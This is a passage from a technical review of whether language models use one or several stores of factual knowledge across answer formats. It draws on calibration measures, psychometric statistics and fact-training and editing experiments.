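Srey and colleagues divide the evidence by the number of tokens in the claim, which puts confidence closer to 50% than the total evidence implies. Suppose a six-token claim has an average log-probability per token of −2.0 after the "true" prompt and −2.3 after the "false" one. The average evidence is 0.3 per token, which gives a confidence of 57% if true and false claims are equally common. The total evidence is 1.8, which gives 86%.

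The test of the contrast method covered 48,680 claims in eight languages and 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method's average calibration error was 12 points, compared with 21 for P(True) normalized against "False". The two methods had almost the same ranking score overall, about 0.69, but in English the contrast method scored 0.78 and P(True) scored 0.74.

The lower calibration error is a weaker result than it seems. In Hindi the error was only 6 points, but the ranking score was 0.58, so much of the low error came from probabilities staying near 50% on a test where about half the claims were true. The calibration also depends partly on the researcher, who has to supply the share of claims that are true. When Srey and colleagues changed that share but kept assuming an even split, the error rose to as much as 40 points. With the correct share, it fell as low as 4.

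### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning affects the four measures differently. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback was badly calibrated on multiple-choice and similar tests because its probabilities were too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides the log-odds by 2.5, fixed most of the problem on three tests. With two options, this turns 95% into 76%. Training with human feedback concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward, so it should also raise their sampling frequency. A tuned model may therefore give the same answer in all of ten samples without knowing any more than it did before tuning.

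Tuning can also make token probability depend more on the prompt. The difference between Kim and Kang's two prompts was weaker in the base versions of their models. It was statistically clear in 11 or 12 of the 20 combinations for the base versions, depending on the score, and in 17 to 19 for the tuned versions. In the study by Srey and colleagues, the contrast between framings had a ranking score of 0.74 in base models without chat formatting and 0.65 in tuned models with it, though the tuned models had lower calibration error. The ranking score of P(True) fell even more.

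It is easy to ask a tuned model for its confidence as a percentage, but the answer may carry little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than the stated percentage does.

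Further training can improve the confidence percentages a model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that calibration training also improved two other confidence measures, one based on token probabilities and one on repeated samples. But the first used the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence, and the second averaged the percentages stated with the most common answer. All three measures therefore depended on stated confidence, so their improvement together doesn't show that the training brought separate measures into agreement.

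### Information or another format?

Probabilities provide information that an answer alone doesn't. With a fixed prompt, token probability and P(True) are often higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model gives Canberra and Sydney nearly equal probabilities, that would also explain why a small change of format reverses its answer, without assuming that it has two stores of knowledge.

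But the number, like the answer, depends on how the model is asked. A P(True) of 80% and a token probability of 25% for "Canberra" don't conflict, and neither is a more direct measure of what the model knows. Qwen's first-token probabilities lean toward "no" and its written ones toward "yes", which is the same kind of bias as preferring a position in a list. Rescaling can correct a bias that affects every answer equally, but Kim and Kang's prompts also changed which answers ranked highest. Most of the change came with the instruction to give a short answer, so probability seems to have stopped spreading over different wordings, which would make token probability a cleaner measure of the same knowledge. It seems less likely, though possible, that the prompts helped the models retrieve the facts, which would fit the unequal-access account.

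## How can statistics tell separate knowledge from noise and bias?

Separate stores of knowledge would make a model's answers differ between formats, but so would guessing, random variation and a preference for certain responses. Each of these causes produces a somewhat different pattern in the answers. Psychologists and educational researchers have long used statistical methods to tell such patterns apart in people, and many of these methods can be applied to a language model with little more than a record of its right and wrong answers.

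### How much guessing can explain

Under the two-out-of-three rule that Liu and colleagues use, a model that guesses independently among four options solves a question with a probability of

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64, or about 16%

The probability of guessing correctly on a true/false wording is 50%. The chance of failing both formats is 0.84 × 0.50, or 42%, so guessing alone would solve 58% of the questions in at least one format. GLM4-9B solved 77%. For questions with ten options, guessing would solve 51%.

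If GLM4-9B always solves the questions whose answers it knows and guesses blindly on the rest, the share it knows is (s − g) / (1 − g), where s is the share it solves and g is the chance that a blind guess is correct.

| Format | Solved | Solved by guessing alone | Known, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 48% | 16% | 38% |
| Open question | 27% | 0% | 27% |
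| Fill-in | 25% | 0% | 25% |

The gap between the true/false and fill-in versions disappears. Multiple choice keeps an advantage, which would be larger if more of the questions had ten options. But even where the scores are equal, the model solved different questions in different formats, and it solved only 12% of the questions in all four.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can reject two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, not 25%. Educational testing handles this with a guessing parameter, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes as the lowest expected score on a question, often above chance when the wrong options are obvious. A model's guesses on the three wordings may also be linked. If it always made the same guess on all three, it would solve 62.5% of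 the questions in at least one format. In either case, guessing only adds successes, so it can't explain why a model fails a true/false question after writing the right answer.

### Difficulty can look like shared knowledge

That 12% is well above the 2% expected if success in each format were independent, so answers across formats seem to depend partly on the same knowledge.

Differences in difficulty alone could produce the same number. Suppose that 30% of the questions are easy and 70% are hard, and that within each group success in one format says nothing about success in another. These invented rates reproduce the model's four accuracies:

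| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 90% | 51% | 63% |
| Multiple choice | 85% | 32% | 48% |
| Open question | 73% | 7% | 27% |
| Fill-in | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Solved in all four | 39% | Under 0.1% | 12% |
| Solved in at least one | Nearly 100% | 70% | 79% |

The invented model solves 12% of the questions in all four formats, the same as GLM4-9B, and 79% in at least one format, compared with 77% for GLM4-9B. Separate stores could easily produce this result, because a fact repeated in many documents is likely to reach every store.

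The same effect appears in real data from two different models. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have separate parameters, so they can't share a store. Each was right about more than 90% of stock prices, but Davidson and colleagues found that their errors fell on the same items more than twice as often as expected by chance. The errors overlap because some prices are harder for any model to know.

To control for this, a researcher can sort facts by popularity and measure the dependence within each group. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 100 popular facts in each of two formats and on 20% of 100 obscure ones, with no link between formats inside either group. It is right in both formats on 64 popular facts and 4 obscure ones. The combined table is:

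| | Right in format B | Wrong in format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in format A** | 68 | 32 |
| **Wrong in format A** | 32 | 68 |

The odds of success in B are 68 to 32 after a success in A and 32 to 68 after a failure. The overall odds ratio is therefore about 4.5, although it is exactly 1 within each group. Popularity could be measured by Wikipedia page views or by the share of other models that get the fact right.

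Either measure of difficulty is imperfect, so some dependence between formats will probably remain after the control, and it may only reflect difficulty that the measure missed. It would be more informative if the dependence vanished, because that would be evidence against a single store. Even among equally popular facts, a model should have stored some more firmly than others, and with a single store it should answer those correctly more often in both formats.

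### Variation within one format

A researcher has to know how often a model's answer changes anyway before blaming a change of format. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, found that trivial changes in layout can change GPT-4o's answer to the same question. When a multiple-choice question about what machines can do that humans cannot was presented in three layouts, differing only in capital letters and spacing, the model gave three different answers: "fly", "answering questions" and "perform work". *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) lists studies that found large changes in accuracy from paraphrasing, letter case, separators, spacing and the order of options, and notes that recent work recommends reporting a range of scores across prompts.

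Disagreement between two wordings in the same format therefore gives a baseline for disagreement between formats. Let *p* be the model's chance of answering a question correctly in one format, over all reasonable wordings, and *q* its chance in another. Two wordings in the first format disagree about correctness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two wordings in different formats disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Averaged over questions,

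disagreement between formats − mean disagreement within formats = average of (*p* − *q*)²

Suppose two open wordings disagree on 18% of questions, two multiple-choice wordings on 22%, and an open and a multiple-choice wording on 30%. The baseline is the average of the first two rates, 20%, so the excess is 10 points. The typical difference between *p* and *q* is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32. If the model is 15 points more accurate on multiple choice overall, that accounts for 0.15², or about 2 of the 10 points. The other 8 come from particular questions that suit one format better than the other.

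Liu and colleagues' corpus has three wordings in every format, which this comparison needs, but their main figures combine the three answers into a majority vote. Voting removes much of the noise on questions the model nearly always gets right. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on each wording, single answers in two formats disagree 18% of the time and majority votes disagree 5% of the time. Voting hardly helps when the model is almost as likely to be wrong as right. With a 60% chance on each wording, single answers disagree 48% of the time and majority votes 46%.

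Repeating one prompt many times doesn't give the right baseline. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this measures only the noise from sampling and misses the variation caused by wording. The paper simulates models that grade texts, including one that always gives a text the same score when the wording of its instructions stays the same. Repeated runs would make this grader look perfectly reliable, but its reliability across wordings is 0.87. They would also make a model that uses greedy decoding look perfectly reliable.

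Noise also weakens correlations. If two formats drew on exactly the same knowledge, random errors in each would still keep the correlation between them below 1. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is the correlation between two wordings in the same format. For the model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options, the observed correlation between open and multiple-choice results is 0.775. Its open answers have a reliability of 1, and its multiple-choice answers have one of 0.60. The corrected correlation is 0.775 / √(1 × 0.60), or 1.00, which is right, since the model uses the same knowledge in both formats.

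Noise alone can explain a low correlation between two scores only if their reliabilities are about as low as the correlation. Gemma-2-2B's scores as generator and as validator on correct trivia answers have a correlation of 0.19, so their reliabilities would need to be near 0.19. Even reliabilities of 0.5, which would mean that a new wording reorders the answers a great deal, give a corrected correlation of only 0.38. The two scores probably differ for a more systematic reason than noise, though that reason could be a preference for common words.

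The correction can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time. If the model in the example always made the same guess on a question it didn't know, its multiple-choice answers would have a reliability of 1, and the corrected correlation would stay at 0.775. A difference in accuracy between two formats also limits how strongly their right-or-wrong scores can correlate. GLM4-9B solved 63% of the true/false versions and 25% of the fill-ins, so the correlation between those scores can't exceed 0.44, even if the model solved the true/false version of every question it solved as a fill-in.

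When several factors vary at once, researchers can use generalizability analysis to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed patients, models, prompt templates, formats and views of the data, and estimated the variance due to each factor and each combination of factors. The study had only one observation for each full combination, so it would have needed repeated runs to separate the highest-order interaction from random error.

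*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses such variances to ask how far a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the instrument. Applied to facts, the same ratio would be

variance of fact × format / (variance of fact × format + variance of fact)

A ratio near 0 would mean that the same facts are easy in every format, and a ratio near 1 would mean that each format has its own easy facts. In the invented comparison above, 8 points remain after removing the general advantage. This is twice the fact × format variance, so that variance is about 0.04. If the variance between facts were 0.10, the ratio would be 0.28. The ratio measures the size of a format effect but can't identify its cause, because a steady bias toward one kind of answer also counts as a fact × format effect.

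### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well a model distinguishes true claims from false ones from how readily it says yes. The theory assumes that each claim produces some amount of evidence, that true claims produce more on average, and that the model accepts a claim when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the averages for true and false claims, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d*′. The position of the threshold is the criterion, *c*. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which it applies to refusals of unsafe requests:

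*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A hit is a true claim that the model accepts, and a false alarm is a false claim that it accepts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true claims and 12% of false ones. Its sensitivity is z(0.80) − z(0.12) = 0.84 − (−1.17), or about 2.0. Its criterion is 0.17, so it leaned slightly toward rejecting claims.

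The same sensitivity predicts accuracy in other formats. If the model saw the right score beside a wrong one and chose the one with more evidence, it would be right with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), or about 92%, where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. With more options, the right answer must have more evidence than every wrong one.

| Task | Accuracy predicted from *d*′ = 2.0 |
|---|---|
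| Judge one claim, with true and false equally common | 84% |
| Choose between two answers | 92% |
| Choose among four | 83% |
| Choose among ten | 68% |
| Choose among thirty | 50% |

One signal can therefore give accuracies from 50% to 92% with no change in what the model knows. GPT 5.4 wrote the correct score 50% of the time, as it would if it chose among about thirty plausible scores. The figure of thirty was chosen to match that result, so it only illustrates how a single signal could produce the gap between verification and generation.

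These predictions assume that the evidence for true and false claims follows normal curves with the same spread, and that the wrong options are as hard to reject as the false claims were. They also assume that the evidence for different options varies independently, that an option's position does not matter, and that all the formats use the same evidence. The guessing correction instead assumes that the model knows 68% of the scores and guesses on the rest, so it predicts 84% on a two-option choice rather than 92%. Giving the model the same scores in pairs would help decide between the two descriptions.

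Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, compared written and multiple-choice answers to trivia questions. For written answers, he used *d*ₐ, a version of *d*′ that allows unequal spreads, to measure how well the average log-probability per token separated right answers from wrong ones. For multiple choice, he converted accuracy with four options into *d*′. If both formats drew on the same signal, the two values should have been close.

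| Model | Written answers (*d*ₐ) | Accuracy with four options | Four options (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.45 | 80% | 1.91 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.97 | 95% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.39 | 98% | 3.31 |

The values did not match, but this is poor evidence of separate stores. The automatic grader missed about 30% of the correct written answers, which probably lowered the first value. The two tuned models had near-perfect scores with options, where a small change in accuracy makes a large difference to *d*′. The two measures also compare different things. With written answers, the evidence has to separate questions a model got right from those it got wrong, while with options it only has to separate answers to the same question.

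Cacioli also found that right answers had a wider spread of evidence than wrong ones in every condition, which breaks the equal-spread assumption. Sensitivity depended heavily on which wrong answers were used. The model's probabilities hardly separated correct answers from its own mistakes (*d*ₐ was about 0 in most conditions), but they clearly separated correct answers from randomly chosen wrong ones (*d*ₐ was between 1.7 and 3.4). A researcher who compares formats with different wrong answers could therefore find different sensitivities in a model with a single store.

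Two related observations help separate a change in bias from a change in sensitivity. According to *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which studies when models apply a user's stated preferences, hits and false alarms tend to rise together when bias changes, while a loss of sensitivity tends to raise false alarms and lower hits. The verification results that Davidson and colleagues report at two levels of reasoning effort show why it helps to calculate both quantities:

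| Model and effort | Accepts true | Accepts false | Average accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini, low | 71% | 46% | 63% | 0.65 | −0.23 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, medium | 91% | 57% | 67% | 1.16 | −0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, low | 78% | 44% | 67% | 0.92 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, medium | 63% | 37% | 63% | 0.66 | 0.00 |

With more effort, GPT 5.4 mini's sensitivity nearly doubled, but a stronger lean toward yes hid much of the gain in its average. Flash Lite lost its lean and some of its sensitivity. These values are rough because the rates combine three topics on which the models differ greatly. Rates near 0% or 100% also make *d*′ unstable. Gemma 7B accepted 99% of correct answers to deduction puzzles and 81% of wrong ones, for a *d*′ of 1.45. If it had accepted 98% of the correct answers, its *d*′ would have been 1.18.

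A stronger test changes the bias on purpose and checks that sensitivity stays the same. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. One version of the prompt said that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and the other said 80%. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two versions for every text. Base models shifted by less than this, and most models with further training shifted by more.

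Laubrock also found models that rated the AI texts as less likely to be AI-written than the human ones. A bias toward answering "human" can't cause this, because it shifts the evidence for every text by the same amount and so doesn't change their order. Likewise, if a change of format made a model rate false claims as more likely to be true than true ones, a bias toward one verdict couldn't explain it.

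Changing the bias alone is difficult in practice. When Cacioli told two models to be conservative, their criterion barely moved, but their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. A fall in *d*′ after a change of format may therefore mean that the new prompt disturbed the model's processing without changing the knowledge it used. For refusals, however, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that instructions mainly changed the bias.

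### One ability or several

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains a table of right and wrong answers with a few hidden quantities. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a model's ability θ and an item's difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose ability is 1 above the difficulty is right 73% of the time. With a guessing floor of 25%, this rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or 80%. To test for a format effect, a researcher can add a separate ability for each format. If the model's ability in free generation is 1 lower, its chance of answering the open version correctly is 50%. The researcher checks whether the extra abilities predict new answers better than a single ability does. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives the general form,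 in which every item has weights, called loadings, on several abilities.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) used item response models to test whether planning in language models is one ability or two, and argues for two. It treated each combination of a language model and a test condition as one test-taker. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) fitted item response models to answers in two formats, rating scales and forced choices between statements, but it studied personality rather than knowledge.

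When language models are the test-takers, a separate format ability means that some models are relatively better at multiple choice than others. It doesn't show that any one model stores a fact twice. Testing that requires treating each fact as the test-taker and the questions about it, in several formats and wordings, as the items. The fact's "ability" is then how firmly the model holds it. If one number per fact explains the results in all formats, a single store is enough to account for them. If verification needs a second number, the formats differ consistently, but that number could as easily measure a bias toward familiar-sounding claims as a second store.

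A multitrait–multimethod table measures several traits by several methods and uses correlations to check whether results depend more on the trait or the method. For factual questions, the traits could be topics and the methods formats. For example, if geography scores in free generation correlated across models at 0.45 with geography scores in multiple choice, but at 0.60 with medicine scores in free generation, the format would matter more than the topic. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents such a table for personality, not facts. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.75, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.60 would be too small to trust.

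State-trace analysis makes fewer assumptions. It plots accuracy in one format against accuracy in another under many conditions. If a single quantity determines both, and more of it never lowers either, the points must lie on one curve that never falls but can otherwise have any shape. If accuracy rises in one format and falls in the other between two conditions, a single such quantity can't explain the results.

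The figures from Davidson and colleagues allow a small version of this test. When the six models are ordered by the share of answers they could write, from 0% for GPT 5.4 nano to 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, their verification averages are 39%, 63%, 67%, 73%, 82% and 83%. The order is the same on both measures, so one quantity is enough to explain both. GPT 5.4 departs slightly from this pattern on basketball scores from around 2013, where it wrote fewer correct answers than Gemini 3 Flash did overall (50% against 62%) but had a higher verification average (84% against 82%). The margins of error on the basketball figures are 5 to 7 points, so this exception isn't good evidence for a second quantity.

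A single rising curve is weak evidence that the formats draw on a single store of knowledge, because larger models tend to be better at everything, and two stores filled from the same training data would also improve together. The test is more useful in cases where performance is likely to differ between formats, such as when facts appear in the training data only as exam questions. Even then, a break in the curve could come from a change in bias.

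### The same wrong answer

Most of these statistics use only whether an answer is right, but which wrong answer a model gives is also informative. A model can give the same right answer in two formats because its training data stated that answer often in many forms. It is less likely to give the same wrong answer in both unless the two answers have a common source. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which tests whether a model understands a task in the same way when the wording or language changes, argues that consistently wrong answers are stronger evidence of the same understanding than consistently right ones.

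Suppose a model answers 100 questions incorrectly in both open-ended and four-option multiple-choice formats, and each of its open-ended answers is one of the three wrong options. If it picked wrong options at random in each format, its answers would match on about 33 questions. But some wrong options are usually more popular than others. If one option attracts 70% of the errors and the other two attract 15% each, independent errors would match on 0.70² + 2 × 0.15², or about 54% of the questions. For example, Sydney is a popular wrong answer for the capital of Australia, so a model that gives it in both formats may only be repeating a common mistake.

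Comparing different models gives a better baseline. A researcher can count how often one model's written mistakes match the mistakes another model makes when choosing from a list. The two models don't share a store of knowledge, so their matches show how tempting the wrong answers are. If a model's written mistakes match its own list mistakes much more often than they match another model's, the extra matches come from something particular to that model.

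Item response theory can also use the particular wrong answer a model chooses to help estimate its ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the nominal response model, which does this by giving each option its own parameters. The paper also notes that the option a model selects, its probabilities for all the options and its probability for the correct one are different kinds of observation. A comparison of mistakes across formats should therefore use the same kind in each format.

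Shared mistakes still have more than one explanation. A bias toward particular responses can't cause many of them when the formats ask for different responses, such as a written name and a letter, but a preference for famous cities could. A model could also store a common misconception from its training data separately for each format, just as it could store a well-known fact twice.

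## Does a fact learned, changed or erased in one format carry over to the others?

Researchers can check whether two formats draw on the same stored knowledge by changing a fact in a known way and then testing it in formats that played no part in the change. A model's existing answers can't show this, because nobody knows how the model learned the facts.

When a change carries over from one format to another, the formats probably have something in common. A change that doesn't carry over is harder to interpret, because the formats may use separate stores, or the training may have changed how the model responds to one kind of prompt and left the stored fact alone.

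### Teaching invented facts

Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families. The models trained on ten sentences about each fact, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", with no questions about the facts and no claims to judge. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked an open question about each fact and had the models judge true and false claims.

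Across the models, verification developed before generation. For a while they judged claims well above chance but wrote almost no correct answers. More training usually closed the gap, and larger models learned faster, but the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end of training. The models' error in predicting the training sentences could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer who watched only that error would miss the gap.

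The models learned facts from one set of plain sentences and could use them in both formats, although they had practised neither. This counts against a version of the separate-stores account in which a model has to learn a fact separately for each format, from that format's own kind of text, such as true/false exercises for verification. It doesn't rule out that each sentence adds the fact to two stores at once, one of which fills faster.

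A single store explains equally well why a model can verify a fact earlier in training than it can generate it. To write "Hoibalbali", the model has to rank every piece of a meaningless name above all the alternatives. When it verifies the claim, both names are in the prompt, and a weak link between them may be enough for "True". Further training strengthens the link until the model can also generate the name.

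The model may not need to know the fact to give these early verdicts. Davidson and colleagues describe false claims that pair an invented name with a real one, such as the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model that had noticed only that the two invented names in the true claim belong together would accept that claim, and it could reject the false one from what it already knew about malaria. Asking whether Hoibalbali cures a different invented disease, or whether it causes Blue Striped Axzazari, would be a harder test. The second question would show whether the model had learned how the two names are related.

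In an earlier attempt, the researchers presented each sentence as the reply to a question about how the two names were related, and the models did not learn well. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that the text around a sentence can affect how well a model learns the fact in it.

### Facts learned in one direction

Both example sentences that Davidson and colleagues give for Hoibalbali name the disease before the drug, and the open question also names the disease and asks for the drug. This order may matter because, according to their summary of earlier research, fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. A model that has read only sentences with the disease first might be unable to answer "Which disease does Hoibalbali cure?"

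The curse makes sense because language models learn by predicting each token from those before it. A sentence that ends in "Hoibalbali" trains a model to produce the drug's name after the disease's name, but not the disease's name after the drug's.

The reversal curse is a clear case of a model having a fact in one form but not in another. The two forms differ in direction and can share the same question format, so the curse isn't direct evidence that generation and verification use separate stores. It does show that training on a sentence need not store the fact in a form the model can use in both directions. The model may store something closer to a one-way link.

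A later study that Davidson and colleagues cite tested models on reversals and simple logical deductions, and found that they generalize much better from facts in the prompt than from facts learned by fine-tuning. Models can therefore reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the limit lies in what fine-tuning stores or in how well the model can retrieve it.

Results are more mixed for facts from a model's original training. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, a list of options closed the gap between reversed and direct questions. This could happen even if a model stores the link in only one direction. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model may be unable to get from the club to Oasis. But if Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis, recall where the band played its first gig and check that against the question.

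This fits the unequal-access account. One-way links may also help explain why verification developed early in the training experiments. A claim about Hoibalbali contains both names, so the model can check it using a link in either direction.

### Facts that fade

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. They started this second stage at four points, the earliest right after the models had learned the invented facts and the latest after 12 more passes through the sentences stating those facts.

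Generation collapsed, while verification declined more gradually and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. This pattern could come from two stores, one of which lasts longer, or from a single link that became too weak for the model to write the answer but stayed strong enough for it to recognize the answer.

The state-trace method can help decide between these explanations. If one strength determines success in both formats, a given level of generation should go with the same level of verification whether the model is learning or forgetting. The collapse itself can't test this, because once generation is near zero, verification can take many values without breaking the rule. A more useful test compares verification at intermediate levels of generation, for example when the model generates 40% of the answers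 correctly while learning and again while forgetting. If verification were much better during forgetting, one strength could not explain both formats.

Another of the study's measurements is harder to reconcile with a single strength. The models' error in predicting the original sentences kept rising after generation had collapsed, but verification stayed fairly steady. If verification depended on how likely the model was to write those sentences, it should have kept falling. However, the error covers every word in a sentence, so it could have risen because the model drifted from the wording of the training sentences, without the link between the two names weakening further.

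The same process may affect frontier models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if developers arrange training data by date, models would learn older facts earlier and lose more of them in later training. That could be one reason GPT 5.4 recognized many old basketball scores that it couldn't produce. But less coverage of older games would have the same effect, and developers rarely disclose the order of their training data.

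### Replacing one fact with another

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training. No sentence stated that the old answer was wrong. When asked open questions, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to judge claims, they accepted the new answer but kept accepting the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

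The new answer reached both formats, as it should if they share information. The old answer survived in only one, which seems to favor separate stores. But the two formats put different demands on the same probabilities. Here are some invented probabilities for the drug's name after the open question, with "Zemorvin" as the replacement:

| Stage | Hoibalbali | Zemorvin |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | One in a billion | One in a billion |
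| After learning the first fact | 90% | One in a billion |
| After the update | 0.1% | 95% |

With greedy decoding, the updated model always writes "Zemorvin", but the question still makes "Hoibalbali" a million times more likely than it was before any training. If the model's verdict depends on that increase, it will accept both names. In the Australian example, the same kind of comparison picked Canberra even though the model was more likely to write "Sydney".

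One store can therefore produce the multi-verse state if it can hold two answers to the same question with different strengths. The result counts against a store with a single slot for each fact, where a new answer erases the old one. Separate stores could also explain it, but only if the same sentences replaced the old answer in the generation store and added the new one alongside it in the verification store, and that difference would need its own explanation.

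A disease can have two cures, so a model that accepts both Hoibalbali and Zemorvin is not necessarily inconsistent. The experiment would be more convincing with facts that allow only one answer at a time.

Weekly music charts meet that condition, because only one song can be at number three in a given week. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same rank in a nearby week. The effect was strongest for songs from one week away and weakened as the gap approached five weeks. Gemini 3 Flash was misled about equally by songs from earlier and later weeks, while GPT 5.4 was misled more often by songs from earlier weeks.

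If old answers had survived updates, the misleading songs should come mainly from earlier weeks, as they did for GPT 5.4. Gemini's pattern fits imprecise memory better. A model that has learned that a song was at number three in early spring, but not exactly when, will also accept it for the weeks on either side. A new chart also doesn't correct the previous one, since both remain true for their own weeks. The chart results show that frontier models confuse neighboring answers, but they are weaker evidence that these models keep an outdated answer alongside its replacement.

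### Practising a format

Liu and colleagues varied how much practice a model had in each format, without trying to change its knowledge of the tested facts. They kept all versions of a question together when they divided their corpus, so none of the 2,366 test questions appeared in training in any format and the model couldn't learn their answers directly. Some training questions may have taught related facts, but most of any improvement should come from better use of what the model already knew, or from better guessing.

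They trained GLM4-9B in several ways. One version was trained only on multiple-choice questions. Another was trained on 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest as multiple choice. These two versions had the same number of training examples, so any difference in their results comes from the variety of formats. A third version was trained on every question in all four formats, which took about twice as many examples. The table shows the share of test questions each version solved.

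| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | At least one format | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 63% | 25% | 27% | 77% | 12% |
| Multiple choice only | 53% | 64% | 23% | 27% | 82% | 12% |
| 30% of questions in four formats, chosen at random | 52% | 74% | 28% | 31% | 90% | 17% |
| All questions in four formats | 53% | 77% | 33% | 34% | 92% | 20% |

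Multiple-choice practice raised the multiple-choice score by 5 points, but the all-format score stayed at 12% and the fill-in score fell slightly. A gain on a multiple-choice exam after this kind of training is weak evidence that a model has learned more facts, because it may only have become better at the exam.

Liu and colleagues gave the model practice in all four formats by converting a random tenth of the training questions, about 950 of them. The all-format score rose to 16%. That increase was more than half of the gain from converting every question. If the model had mainly been learning new facts, converting ten times as many questions should have helped much more. Because the gain came early and then leveled off, the model seems more likely to have been learning how to answer.

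Converting the tenth of the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most across formats gave an all-format score of 17%. With 2,366 test questions, a difference of less than a point could be due to chance, and random selection did about as well overall on Llama-3.1-8B. After full training, Llama-3.1-8B's all-format score rose from 7% to 13%, still below the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama's 15%. GLM4-32B's score rose from 26% to 31%.

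Part of GLM4-9B's improvement came from a higher fill-in score rather than better agreement between formats. Before training, the model also solved 49% of its correct fill-in questions in all three other formats. If that share had stayed the same, the higher fill-in score alone would have raised the all-format score from 12% to 16%. The share rose to 60%, which accounts for the other 4 points. Better true/false answers probably contributed to that rise, because a question counts only if the model solves it in every format.

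The true/false gain of 15 points is the largest and the hardest to interpret. It closely matches the rise in questions solved in at least one format, from 77% to 92%. When Liu and colleagues tested the same model on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, its true/false score barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%, and its open-question score rose by only about a point. Reasoning tasks may benefit less from this training. GLM4-9B may also have learned how language models tend to word false statements, because language models wrote the true/false statements in both the training and test questions.

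The gain on open questions, from 27% to 34%, is better evidence about knowledge. Practice on other questions is unlikely to have added these answers to a store used only for open questions. The model probably already had many of them, or could work them out, but failed to give them. The scores don't show whether practice helped the model retrieve those answers or express them, so they fit both the unequal-access account and the answering-stage account.

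### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model without fully retraining it. Researchers usually test an edit by asking the same question again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, also asked it in other formats. In their example, an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. The edited model should name Pachocki when the question is reworded, pick him from a list, and correctly answer yes/no questions about him and the reversed question.

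Older tests of editing were too easy because they included questions that models could already answer. Before any editing, Llama2-7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three of these tests. Huang and colleagues therefore collected questions that each model got wrong, using about 2,000 for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One fine-tuning method that had scored about 100% on the older tests corrected only around 60% of the wrong answers in two of the models.

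Even before editing, the models got some of the other versions right, although they had failed the direct question about every one of these facts. This is another case of answers changing with the format, but guessing would produce some correct answers to the yes/no and multiple-choice versions.

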